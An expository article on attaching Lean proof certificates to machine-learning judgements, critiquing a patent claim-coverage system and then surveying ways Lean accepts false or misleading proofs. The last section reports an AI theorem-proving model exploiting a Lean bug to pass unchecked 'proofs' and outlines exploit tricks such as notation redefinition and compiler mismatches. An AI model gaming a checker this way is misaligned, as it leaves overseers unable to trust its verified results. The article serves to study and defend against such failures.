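# Proof certificates for machine-learning judgements: what a proof assistant can guarantee and what stays probabilistic

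## What is a proof certificate, and what does a proof assistant check?

A proof certificate is data that accompanies the output of a computation and that an independent program can use to confirm a stated property of that output. The idea comes partly from the study of algorithms and partly from formal mathematics, where people have long used proof assistants. Proof assistants are programs, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, in which people write statements and proofs precisely enough for a machine to check every step. More recently, researchers have tried to attach certificates to the outputs of learned models, whose workings nobody can follow line by line.

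In patent law, for example, a claim lists the elements of an invention, and a lawyer may want to know whether a product contains them. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) works through a claim whose elements include several memory devices mounted on a circuit board. A model compares this wording with passages from a product's datasheet, and the best match scores 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

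One can prove that the score of 0.87 lies between 0 and 1, that it exceeds the threshold of 0.65 in Koomullil's example, and that it is the largest score the model gave to any of the passages. If it enters a weighted average with other scores, one can also prove that the average is right. But one cannot prove from the number that the datasheet describes memory devices mounted on a circuit board, because that depends on what the words mean. A companion paper, *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), separates "computational verification", which shows that a result follows from given inputs, from "semantic verification", which would show that the result is true of the world. It attempts only computational verification. Much of the subject consists of working out how far that can help answer the lawyer's question.

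### Certificates

The number 8,051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Someone who checks this by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes will fail 22 times before finding a divisor. If the claim comes with the factors 83 and 97, checking it takes one multiplication. The pair of factors is a certificate. The sender may have found them with a clever algorithm, a lucky guess or a program full of bugs, but the multiplication still proves that 8,051 is composite. The gap in effort between finding factors and checking them widens quickly as the numbers grow.

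McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) describe the general form of certificate checking in *Certifying Algorithms*. A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y together with a witness w, whereas an ordinary program returns only y, which the user has to take on trust. A separate checker accepts the triple (x, y, w) only if w proves that y is a correct output for x.

One of their examples, the greatest common divisor, shows what "proves" demands here. Suppose a program reports that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. Two divisions confirm that 18 divides both numbers, but they do not rule out a larger common divisor. An extended version of Euclid's algorithm also returns the integers 4 and −5, which satisfy

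4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must divide the left side of this equation, so it must also divide 18 and cannot be larger than 18. The user has to understand that short argument, but does not need to know Euclid's algorithm or why suitable integers always exist.

The approach came partly from a bug in the software library LEDA. In 1991 LEDA gained a program for testing whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Two years later a researcher sent Mehlhorn and a colleague, Stefan Näher, a planar drawing of a graph that the program had classified as non-planar. The algorithm was well known and correct, but the programmer had implemented it incorrectly. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way that its user can easily check.

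A certificate of this sort covers one output. The program that was right about 252 and 198 may be wrong about the next pair, in which case the checker will reject its answer. This narrow scope is a large part of the appeal for machine learning, because a checker can verify one output of a model with billions of parameters without any proof about the model's general reliability.

### Proof terms, search and the kernel

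Factors suit one kind of question. A proof assistant offers a single format of certificate for any statement that one can express in its language. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, give an example that fits on two lines:

```lean
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as odd if there is some k for which n = 2k + 1. The word `Prop` marks this as a statement to prove, not a value to compute. The second line states that 3 is odd and gives a proof after the sign `:=`. The proof consists of the number 1, which serves as k, and the instruction `by decide`, which tells Lean to work out the proof of 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. The 1 serves the same purpose as 83 and 97 did for 8,051.

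Lean expands the second line into a proof term, a formal object with every step filled in. In Lean's logic, each proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type, much as 3 is a term of the type of natural numbers. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has the claimed type. A small part of the program, the kernel, does this check, and Lean accepts the proof only if the term passes.

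Finding the term is harder than checking it. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of predicate logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"), whether it has a proof. But a machine can always check whether a given p is a proof of a given statement A, as Barendregt (2007) points out in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*. A mathematician can therefore use any method to find the term, such as writing it by hand, using tactics (small programs that build proof terms), or asking a language model. According to Lean's reference manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness, since the kernel checks every term that a tactic produces. Freer and Subramanian argue that, for the same reason, we can leave the search to an arbitrarily complex and unreliable AI system.

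This division of labour goes back to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) describes the system he conceived in 1968 as the first theorem prover that actually worked. De Bruijn wanted proof checkers to be small enough for a person to verify their code by hand. The "de Bruijn criterion" now usually has a slightly different meaning, which is that a sceptic must be able to check the complete low-level proof with a small independent program. Paulson (2022) takes this definition from Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*. Lean meets this criterion. Its kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++ according to Freer and Subramanian, or about 5,000 according to Koomullil. Lean's chief architect writes in *Verified Collaboration* (de Moura, 2025) that users can export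 a proof to outside checkers or write a checker of their own. A small kernel is less likely to contain faults, but it can still have them.

Some proof assistants perform each step of a proof without recording it. Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF worked this way in the 1970s because computer memory was scarce. Its programming language ensured that only the rules of inference could create an object of the type "theorem". Isabelle descends from LCF. Paulson, who built Isabelle and defends its not storing proofs, grants that a sceptic has to trust such a kernel, because the system produces no proof to check elsewhere. This matters a good deal when a certificate has to pass from the company that runs a model to a customer or a regulator, though it may make little difference to a mathematician working alone. Proof-carrying code is a precedent for such a transfer. A supplier ships a program with a proof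 that it obeys a safety rule, and the recipient checks the proof. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a version with fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code.

When a kernel accepts a proof, what has happened is quite narrow. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a course text, writes it as

check((), p, A) = true,

where A is the statement fixed at the start, p is a complete proof term, and the empty brackets mean that no hypotheses remain open. How p came about plays no part, and neither does what anyone hoped A would mean. If the first line of the Lean example had read `n = 2 * k` by mistake, the kernel would have accepted a proof that 4 is odd. The check is meaningful, as Lean's manual puts it in its section on validating proofs, only if the formal statement corresponds to its intended meaning.

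### What "probabilistic" means

The word "probabilistic" can describe at least three different situations when applied to learned models. A common objection is that nothing can be proved about these models because they are probabilistic, and the strength of that objection depends on the situation.

The score of 0.87 comes from a deterministic computation. The model turns two texts into lists of numbers and compares the lists, and it returns 0.87 every time it receives the same two texts, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The score looks probabilistic only because readers take a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that the texts match. Many classifiers add to this impression because their outputs are scaled to be positive and add up to 1, as probabilities do. But any list of positive numbers can be scaled that way, so the scaling alone does not show how likely an answer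 is to be correct. A proof assistant treats such a model as an ordinary, though very large, mathematical function.

A language model usually involves chance because it draws each word at random from a distribution it has computed. Suppose a model, asked whether the datasheet matches the claim, outputs "yes" with probability 0.87 and "no" with probability 0.13. Two runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.87 × 0.13, or about 23%. No proof can establish in advance which answer the model will output. Once there is an answer, it is fixed text, and a checker can examine it just as it would examine guessed factors of a number.

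Checking can also involve chance. McConnell and colleagues describe a 1977 method for checking a claimed matrix product AB = C, where all entries are 0 or 1 and arithmetic is modulo 2. The checker picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. A correct C always passes, while a wrong C fails each trial with probability at least one half, so a wrong C passes twenty independent trials less than once in a million times. Each trial takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. A proof assistant's kernel, by contrast, always returns the same result for the same term and statement. But a proof assistant can check the *theorem* that each trial catches a wrong product at least half the time, and although this theorem concerns a probability, its proof is as certain as the proof that 3 is odd.

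Other claims are about how often a model is right. Someone who calls a score of 0.87 "87% reliable" is claiming that, of all the pairs of texts that score about 0.87, about 87 in 100 really match. Statisticians call a model calibrated when stated confidence and frequency agree in this way. A deterministic model can still be poorly calibrated. If experts examine 1,000 pairs that scored 0.87 and find 610 matches, the score is badly misleading as a probability, even though the function has not changed and all the arithmetic done with its outputs still checks. The computation of a single score cannot reveal this problem. Checking calibration requires cases with known answers, and applying the result to new cases requires an assumption that connects the two. This is usually exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the old cases and the new one would leave their joint probability unchanged.

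### The trust boundary

Koomullil's two papers use the term "trust boundary" for the division between what the checker proves and what it takes as given. In the patent system, a learned model splits the claim into elements, extracts the evidence and assigns the scores, and none of this is proved. Lean receives the scores as fixed numbers and checks proofs about what happens to them afterwards. Koomullil compares this to a formally verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but not the figures typed into it.

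This guarantees only that the result follows if these inputs and assumptions are right. In Lean, a proof of such a conditional statement, "A implies B", is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so using it to prove B requires a proof of A.

How much the condition matters depends on the conclusion. Proving that 0.87 exceeds 0.65 requires no assumption about language or patents. But to conclude that the datasheet discloses the memory devices, one has to add a premise, for instance that two texts match whenever the model scores them at 0.65 or more. The kernel can check the trivial step from premise to conclusion, but the conclusion depends on a premise that nobody has proved. An unproved premise that a model or a person judged something correctly is an oracle assumption. This one is almost certainly false as stated, since some high-scoring pair will fail to match, and a valid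 proof from a false premise can have a false conclusion.

The paper on language-model pipelines sorts the assumptions behind a certificate into four tiers: Lean's own axioms, standard theorems not yet available in Lean's library in the required form, cryptographic assumptions, and the judgements of models or people. Koomullil expects the second and third tiers to disappear as formal libraries grow. That seems optimistic for cryptography, because writing down a hash function in Lean does not prove that collisions are hard to find. The last tier matters most here, and Koomullil accepts that it is permanent. His software contains five such assumptions, including that a language model correctly classifies whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. He asks anyone relying on this assumption to keep test results from the relevant field, state which documents it covers, and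 repeat the evaluation monthly. Naming the assumption gives an auditor something definite to test, though it does not make the assumption more likely to be true.

### What a certificate can be about

The choice of which object the certificate describes determines the boundary between what a proof assistant can guarantee and what stays probabilistic. The computation that follows the score is the easiest object to handle. The proof takes a score of 0.87 as given and deals with thresholds, averages and rules of inference, which involve small, exact quantities.

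A certificate can also describe the model itself. The statement being proved then includes the network's weights, and might be that the score stays above 0.65 for every input within a certain distance of a given one. Such a statement can cover far more inputs than any test could. It is still about the network as a mathematical function, though, and the chip that runs the network may round numbers differently from the function in the proof. Barendregt made the same point about industrial proofs, which apply to mathematical descriptions of a product and its behaviour rather than to the product itself.

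A certificate can also concern an error rate. A typical theorem is that the set of candidate answers a procedure returns will include the right one at least 90% of the time, provided that the cases are exchangeable. The theorem need not mention the model's weights or any particular score, so it can hold for a model that nobody understands. It does not prove whether this datasheet describes memory devices on a circuit board.

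## How is a learned similarity score turned into something a proof assistant can check?

Koomullil's patent system, which he described in April 2026, reduces a set of similarity scores to one percentage, called claim coverage, and proves some facts about it in Lean. Claim coverage is the weighted share of a patent claim's elements that the evidence matches. A reader can do the whole calculation by hand, so it is easy to see what the proofs add.

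### From texts to exact numbers

The pipeline starts with a patent claim and a product document. A language model splits the claim into elements, gives each one a type (such as "structural" for a physical part or "quantitative" for a numerical limit), and lists which elements depend on which others. Other software splits the product document into passages. Lean checks that the resulting structure is well formed, but it isn't given the original claim, so it can't detect mistakes in how the claim was split, and the certificate will contain them.

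The system then scores every element against every passage by mixing two measures. The lexical measure compares the words in the two texts and gives rare words more weight. The semantic measure compares embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a neural network turns the texts. For two texts a and b, the score is

M(a, b) = α × lexical similarity + (1 − α) × semantic similarity,

where α is a setting between 0 and 1. The later proofs use only one property of M, which is that its values lie between 0 and 1. They would work just as well if M returned random numbers in that range. They do not even require a text to match itself perfectly. If all the words of a text are missing from the system's vocabulary, its lexical similarity to itself is 0, and it scores only 1 − α against an identical copy.

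Koomullil assumes that both measures lie between 0 and 1, but embeddings are usually compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which can be negative. A valid certificate still cannot contain a negative score, because Lean separately requires a proof that every score is in range.

The model outputs each score as a floating-point number, the approximate decimal format that computers normally use, in which 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. The Lean tactics that Koomullil relies on work with whole numbers and exact fractions, so the system rounds each score to the nearest of 10,001 evenly spaced values from 0/10,000 to 10,000/10,000. The score of 0.87 becomes 8,700/10,000, which Lean can compare exactly with a threshold of 6,500/10,000.

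### From scores to claim coverage

The best match for an element v is the highest score that any passage s in the document gets against it:

β(v) = max M(v, s), taken over all passages s.

One element of a claim often depends on another, as memory devices mounted on a circuit board depend on the board. Koomullil represents each dependency as an arrow in a graph. The graph has to be acyclic, meaning that no chain of dependencies leads back to where it began, because otherwise the next step would be circular.

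That step replaces each best match with an effective score. It uses a threshold θ, which is 0.65 in the example:

eff(v) = β(v), if eff(u) ≥ θ for every element u that v depends on;

eff(v) = 0, otherwise.

An element with no dependencies keeps its best match. The test uses the effective score of u, not its best match, so if an element near the start of a chain fails, every element after it fails too.

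Claim coverage is the weighted average of the effective scores, as a percentage:

W = 100 × (sum of w(v) × eff(v)) / (sum of w(v)).

The weight w(v) depends on the element's type. A preamble, the introductory part of a claim, gets 0.3 because it rarely limits what the patent covers. Structural elements get 1.0. Functional elements, connections and signals get 1.5, and quantitative limits get 2.0. Clauses beginning with "wherein" get 3.0 because Koomullil thinks they usually contain the core of the invention. He has legal reasons for this ranking but concedes that no case law or empirical study supports the particular numbers.

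The first three elements of his example claim are a printed circuit board, memory devices mounted on it, and the organisation of those devices into "a first number of ranks". (A rank is a group of memory chips that the computer addresses together.) Their best matches are 0.90, 0.87 and 0.82, and their weights are 0.3, 1.0 and 2.0. Each element after the first depends on the one before it. All three scores are above 0.65, so none of them drops to zero, and

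W = 100 × (0.3 × 0.90 + 1.0 × 0.87 + 2.0 × 0.82) / 3.3 = 100 × 2.78 / 3.3 ≈ 84.2%.

### The threshold cliff

Suppose the memory devices had scored 0.66 instead of 0.87. They would still pass, and claim coverage would be 100 × 2.57 / 3.3, or 77.9%. At 0.64 they would fail. The third element would then lose its whole score, even though its own match of 0.82 has not changed:

W = 100 × (0.27 + 0.64 + 0) / 3.3 ≈ 27.6%.

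Lowering one score by 0.02 has reduced the result from 77.9% to 27.6%, and the lower score itself accounts for less than one percentage point of that drop. Lean certifies both results equally well. The program that builds the certificates accepts any scores between 0 and 1, and the proofs have the same form in both cases. A careful reader could tell from the scores that the result is close to a jump, but the certificate doesn't measure how close.

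Similarity scores are not usually precise enough for a difference of 0.02 to mean much. In his follow-up paper, Koomullil gives the example of a query whose score falls from 0.84 to 0.71 when someone rephrases it.

Because of the cliff, Koomullil's bound on the effect of rounding holds only if rounding does not carry any score across the threshold. He argues that rounding moves each score by at most 0.0001, so it can move claim coverage by at most 0.01 percentage points, because an average cannot shift more than the numbers in it do. This is true of the effective scores, but rounding happens earlier, to the best matches, and an effective score can jump when a best match barely moves. If the memory devices scored 0.64996, rounding would lift them to 0.6500 and they would pass, making claim coverage 77.6% instead of 27.9%.

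A cut-off makes sense because, under the all-elements rule in US patent law, a product infringes a claim only if it contains every element, so each element must be judged present or missing. But the formula follows this rule only loosely. An element that scores 0.64 counts as missing when the formula scores the elements that depend on it, yet it still adds 0.64 to the total. A missing element also only lowers the final percentage, whereas under the rule it means there is no infringement.

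### What the certificate proves

The Lean program takes the best matches, the threshold and a proof that the scores lie between 0 and 1. It returns a record containing these inputs, the resulting claim coverage and five proofs.

| Field | Statement |
|---|---|
| `p_acyclic` | No element depends on itself, either directly or through other elements. |
| `p_lattice` | For rounded scores, if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c. |
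| `p_propag` | If an element depends on one whose effective score is below the threshold, its own effective score is 0. |
| `p_bounded` | Claim coverage lies between 0 and 100. |
| `p_deps` | The claim coverage in the record equals the output of the program's claim-coverage function on these scores and this threshold. |

The most substantial of these is `p_propag`. A programmer could easily test the best matches by mistake where the rule calls for effective scores. A failure would then stop after one step instead of continuing down the chain, and Lean would reject the proof. But `p_propag` covers only half of the rule, because it does not require an element to keep its score when everything it depends on has passed. Koomullil argues for that half informally, outside Lean.

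This leaves a large gap. A program that gave every element an effective score of 0, and so reported 0% claim coverage for every product, would satisfy all five fields. Someone would have to read the code to find the fault, though anyone who did would notice it, since Koomullil's function for effective scores is short, with one equation per element.

The proof of `p_acyclic` gives each element a depth, from 0 for the circuit board to 6 for the last element in the longest chain. Lean checks that every dependency leads from a deeper element to a shallower one. A loop would have to return to its starting depth, so there cannot be one. This proves a fact about the graph, not about the product, and every certificate for the same claim contains the same proof.

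The remaining fields are nearly true by definition. `p_lattice` holds for any numbers in their usual order, whatever they represent. It is the only one of the five that uses the type with 10,001 values, because the other compiled functions accept any fractions between 0 and 1. `p_bounded` holds because an average of numbers between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1. It would catch a mistake such as multiplying by 100 twice, but little else.

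The proof of `p_deps` is `rfl`, Lean's proof that something equals itself. The program fills in the claim coverage by calling the claim-coverage function, so the equation could hardly fail. The proof is still useful after the certificate is passed on, because changing the entry to 95% would break it. However, the entry is a formula applied to the listed scores, and none of the five fields gives its decimal value. A proof that it equals 82.3% to one decimal place would be a sensible addition and should not be hard to write.

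Koomullil's general design for a certificate also has places for the claim and the product evidence, but the compiled version leaves them out and starts from the best matches. It therefore does not prove that 0.87 was the highest score among the passages, and somebody who receives only the certificate cannot tell which passage received that score. They would also need the scoring records and would have to run the axiom audit, which rejects certificates that rest on unapproved assumptions.

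### What Koomullil compiled and what he only sketched

The patent paper contains six main algorithms for five kinds of analysis. Koomullil wrote in a later summary that it "compiled one closed path", meaning that he implemented one complete route from inputs to certificate in Lean and Lean's kernel accepted it. That route runs from the best matches to claim coverage and includes the five proofs and the function that assembles them.

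He presents most of the other results as informal sketches of proofs that he intends to write in Lean. One sketch argues that better evidence never lowers claim coverage, because raising a score can only help the elements that depend on it to pass. The argument is short and convincing, but the certificate adds nothing to it until somebody formalises it.

The other analyses are further from completion. They include a search for evidence that a product does not infringe, a comparison of different readings of a claim, and a check that several patents use a term in the same way. This last check compares a language model's descriptions of what the term means in each patent. Two descriptions agree only if their text is identical after some tidying, so differently worded descriptions of the same meaning count as a conflict.

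Koomullil argues that even without these proofs, the kernel would reject any faulty certificate. This is a good argument once someone has written down exactly what each certificate should prove. For most of these analyses, he has so far only named the proof fields and described them in English, and a kernel cannot check a proof against an English description.

### One claim under two readings

Koomullil tests the system on a synthetic claim with 15 elements, about a memory module that presents a different number of ranks to the host computer than it physically contains. Lawyers often disagree about how broadly to read a claim, so he scores this one twice. The broad reading allows "a first number of ranks" to be any number and accepts any mechanism for "rank translation". The narrow reading requires a 2:1 ratio between the two rank counts and a dedicated circuit for the translation.

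Under the broad reading, every element scores at least 0.77, and claim coverage is 82.3%. The dependencies have no effect here, so coverage is lower than the plain average of the scores, 83.8%, only because of the weights.

Under the narrow reading, only two best matches change, but four effective scores fall:

| Element | Weight | Best match, broad | Best match, narrow | Effective score, narrow |
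|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number of ranks | 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Output signals correspond to first number of ranks | 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Rank translation | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Translation of memory commands | 3.0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 |

Claim coverage falls to 53.3%. Of the 29 percentage points lost, 5.7 come directly from the two lower scores and 23.3 from elements that drop to zero because something they depend on has failed. Oddly, the element about output signals keeps its best match score of 0.78, even though its wording also contains the disputed phrase "first number of ranks". It ends up at zero anyway, but the example shows how much the result depends on choices somebody makes before Lean is involved.

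Koomullil counts a claim as satisfied when its claim coverage is at least 70%, so this claim is satisfied under one reading but not the other. He also finds that narrowing either term alone would change the outcome. The result is clear for "first number of ranks", since narrowing it alone produces the full drop to 53.3%. It is close for "rank translation", since narrowing that term alone gives 68.7%, and with a cut-off of 68% the outcome would not have changed. Knowing which disputed term decides the outcome could be useful to a lawyer, perhaps more than the percentage, but the answer is only as reliable as the scores and cut-offs used to reach it.

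The 70% cut-off fits badly with the all-elements rule. Suppose the product did not translate memory commands, so that element scored 0 under the broad reading. No other element depends on it, so the other scores would stay the same and claim coverage would be 72.3%. The system would count the claim as satisfied even though one of its most important elements was missing, and there could be a valid proof for every step of the calculation.

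### A bound that holds for any weights

Since nobody has validated the weights, Koomullil asks how far the broad result depends on them. A weighted average can never be lower than the smallest number in it. The smallest effective score under the broad reading is 0.77, so

W ≥ 100 × 0.77 = 77%

for any positive weights whatsoever. A critic who thinks that "wherein" clauses deserve a weight of 1 or 10 instead of 3 still has to accept that claim coverage exceeds 70%, given the scores. This may be the most useful result in the paper, because it removes a doubtful input from the argument altogether. The proof is ordinary arithmetic and is not part of the compiled certificate.

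Under the narrow reading, however, the choice of weights can change the answer. Three elements have an effective score of zero and the highest remaining score is 0.90, so suitable weights could push claim coverage close to 0% or close to 90%. Only fairly lopsided weights would reverse the answer. With equal weights, claim coverage is 66.5%, below the cut-off.

One can treat the scores in a similar way. If all 15 scores in the broad reading were 0.12 lower, each would still be at least 0.65, no element would drop to zero, and claim coverage would be 70.3%. Since higher scores never reduce claim coverage, the claim remains satisfied as long as no score is more than 0.12 too high. Lowering every score by 0.13 gives 69.3%, but lowering them by 0.14 gives 51.6%, because the score for the element about output signals falls to 0.64, and that element and two others drop to zero. A lawyer would learn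 more from a proof of this safety margin than from a proof that claim coverage lies between 0 and 100%. Koomullil discusses the effect of lower scores, but his certificate has no field for such a margin.

### Why "clear" works in only one direction

Freedom to operate means that a company can sell a product without infringing somebody else's patent. To assess it, Koomullil's procedure looks for any claim element whose best match is below the threshold, instead of using claim coverage. If it finds one, it returns "clear" and a certificate, because the all-elements rule requires every element to be present for infringement. If every element reaches the threshold, it returns "risk" and a list of the weakest matches.

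In his example, the claim describes a filter that reduces high-frequency noise, and the product is an amplifier with no filter. The first element scores 0.58, which is below 0.65, so the procedure returns "clear" without checking the second.

A "risk" answer means only that the procedure found no element it could rule out, and Koomullil says that a patent attorney must then decide whether the product infringes. A "clear" answer comes with a proof that no passage in the document scored 0.65 or more for a particular element. He describes this as a formal proof of non-infringement, conditional on the scores being accurate. Even with that condition, the description overstates the result, because it depends on what the document includes. Adding a passage can raise an element's best score but never lower it, so a short, uninformative datasheet is the easiest way to get a "clear". The system would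 clear nearly any product if it were given only the page with the warranty terms.

Under the doctrine of equivalents, a US court can find infringement even when an element is literally missing, if the product has something that performs substantially the same function in substantially the same way with the same result. Koomullil has only sketched a separate analysis for such cases. It scores function, way and result separately and requires all three scores to reach a lower threshold.

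He applies it to the same filter claim, this time with a product that does contain filters. The "way" score is 0.38 against a threshold of 0.45, so the second element counts as absent and claim coverage is 28.3%. If that score were 0.60, claim coverage would be 68.3%. Coverage also jumps at the threshold in this calculation, from 28.3% at a "way" score of 0.44 to 58.3% at 0.45. A product that is "clear" in the literal analysis may therefore still not be clear in this one.

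### What nobody has tested

The memory-module claim is synthetic, so there is no court decision to compare the results with, and Koomullil has not tested the system on any claim that a court has ruled on. His 82.3% and 53.3% show that the calculation works as designed, but not whether products with high claim coverage tend to infringe. The experiments in the follow-up paper use a public question-answering dataset and a simulated file system, and Koomullil leaves tests on patent data for later.

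Koomullil gives no running times for the patent system. He expects the scoring to take longest, since each additional element requires about 38,400 multiplications with 50 passages and embeddings of 768 numbers each. He expects the kernel's work to take less time, though he warns that Lean's exhaustive check of the dependency graph might time out on claims with many elements. He reports that the later paper's Lean code builds in about ten seconds on ordinary hardware, but that is the time needed to build a software library, not to analyse a patent.

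Koomullil also has a commercial interest in the subject. In a press release, Ascendr (2026), a Maryland company that builds AI systems for intellectual property and research teams, names him as its founder and chief executive. This doesn't affect the compiled proofs, which anyone with the code can recheck, but it is a reason for more caution about whether the certificates would help a lawyer reach better conclusions. He proposes comparing the weights with analyses from decided cases. The threshold of 0.65 needs the same comparison, since a small error there can do much more damage than a poor choice of weights.

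## How far can a proof that the checker accepted be trusted?

Koomullil wants his patent certificates to convince people who do not trust the company that issued them. If such a person runs Lean on a certificate and sees no errors, the proof is very unlikely to contain an honest mistake. But there are several ways to get Lean to accept a false or misleading theorem, and the crudest takes one word. An AI system that keeps trying until Lean accepts something can stumble on one of these ways, even if nobody involved is dishonest.

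### Placeholders and the axiom audit

People who write long proofs in Lean often leave gaps to fill in later and mark each one with `sorry`, which uses an axiom that proves any statement. Lean shows a warning, but the kernel accepts the finished term because its rules allow axioms. Koomullil considers a program that fills every proof field with `sorry`. Every field would pass the kernel's check without proving anything.

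He therefore requires an axiom audit as well. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, including those it inherits from other theorems. He rejects a certificate if the list contains anything except these three:

- `propext`: if two propositions imply each other, they are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one member, one can pick a member from it.
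- `Quot.sound`: if one decides to treat related objects as the same, they become equal, as the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) do when they stand for fractions.

Mathematicians use these principles all the time, and few would doubt a theorem because of them. Lean's manual lists seven standard axioms in all. The others include the one behind `sorry` and some that let a proof rely on compiled code.

The audit also lists by name any axiom that the author of a certificate has added, such as the oracle assumption "the model classifies passages correctly". If the author makes that assumption a hypothesis of the theorem instead, the audit won't list it, and readers will have to find it in the theorem's statement.

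### Trusting the compiler

The kernel can do calculations, but slowly. The tactic `native_decide` is faster because it compiles a calculation to machine code, runs it, and adds the answer as an axiom. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler, which is far more complicated than its kernel. It also depends on any code that programmers have told the compiler to use in place of a Lean definition, because Lean does not check that the two agree.

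Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, a thread on Lean's discussion forum, shows that a few lines of code are enough to abuse this. He defines a constant as `true` and tells the compiler to use `false` in its place. The kernel proves that the constant is true from its definition, while `native_decide` runs the compiled code and reports that it is false. Anything follows from a contradiction, so this code can prove any theorem.

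Hanson planted his mismatch, but *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes one that was already in Lean. The security company Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code, in a library function that cuts a piece out of a string. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Trail of Bits used this fault to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, a theorem whose real formalisation, by Anthropic, takes 13 million lines.

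The fault affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, and version 4.34.0 fixed it in September 2026. The kernel worked correctly, but the proof relied on a false axiom. The audit listed that axiom alongside the usual three, so anyone who applied Koomullil's rule would have rejected the proof.

### Theorems that are not what they seem

An audit doesn't flag a theorem that is proved but doesn't mean what it appears to mean. Rute (2025) gives a two-line example in *A better Lean checker*. The first line makes Lean read + between natural numbers as multiplication. The second states that 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because 1 × 0 = 0. The file compiles, the audit reports no problem, and Lean displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. The tool `lean4checker`, which runs a compiled proof through the kernel again, also accepts it. The supplier of a patent certificate could redefine "at least" in the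 same way, so that a score of 0.58 appeared to reach a threshold of 0.65.

Sometimes the theorem never reaches the kernel. In 2025, a DeepSeek theorem-proving model produced "proofs" that exploited a bug that made Lean drop the theorem without checking it. According to Rute, people had believed that only specially written code could cause this, but the model's proofs used everyday tactics. Running `lean4checker` would not have been enough, because it checks the theorems it finds and does not detect that one is missing. Rute expects more of these cases. Developers often train such models by rewarding them for each proof the checker accepts, so a model that finds a loophole by trial and error will learn to use it again.

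Later versions of the tools still leave much of this to the reader. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested seven small files with Lean 4.34.1. One is a genuine proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Five others appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the last appears to prove that 1 is prime, yet Lean reports a successful build for all seven. The axiom audit catches two of the six deceptive files, and a second pass through the kernel catches one more. The other three rely on misleading definitions and pass every automated check, including one by a separately written kernel, so only someone who reads the definitions will notice the problem.

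### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel can also have a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's developers fixed two of these within a week in July 2026.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and version 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. While Lean is building a definition, the definition may contain free variables, which are names for things not yet supplied, but a finished definition must not contain any. The kernel enforced this rule for theorems and ordinary definitions but did not enforce it for "opaque" ones, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. To exploit the gap, an attacker needed a malicious metaprogram, which is code that runs in the same process as the kernel while Lean processes a file. Lean's release notes (2026) point out that such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted,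 so the bug created no new danger.

The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, written with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, the statement in Lean that should have no proof. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, writes that the developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

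The fault was in how the kernel handled nested types. A Lean definition of a new type lists the ways to build its members, and these can use the new type inside an existing one. For example, a tree can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel replaces "list of trees" with a temporary type and checks that instead. If the existing type took an argument that it never used, the replacement dropped that argument and the kernel never checked it, so an attacker could hide a meaningless expression there. Lean's front end, which reads ordinary source code, does check these arguments, but Kumar's proof bypassed it by using a metaprogram to send the definition straight to the kernel.

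Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Nanoda did check the hidden argument, but it had an unrelated bug. When a Lean expression takes a component out of a data structure, it includes the name of the structure's type. The old version of nanoda did not verify that name, so it accepted an expression that treated one type of structure as another. Kumar's proof had such an expression in the hidden argument, which Lean's kernel did not check.

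A fix for nanoda had come out a week before the Lean bug was reported, but the copy that accepted the proof predated the fix. De Moura reports that Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for Lean, suspects that both bugs were found at about the same time because models have become good enough to find them.

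The axiom audit did not expose the bug because the proof of `False` uses no axioms. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2, proofs exploiting the bug could also pass comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted authors.

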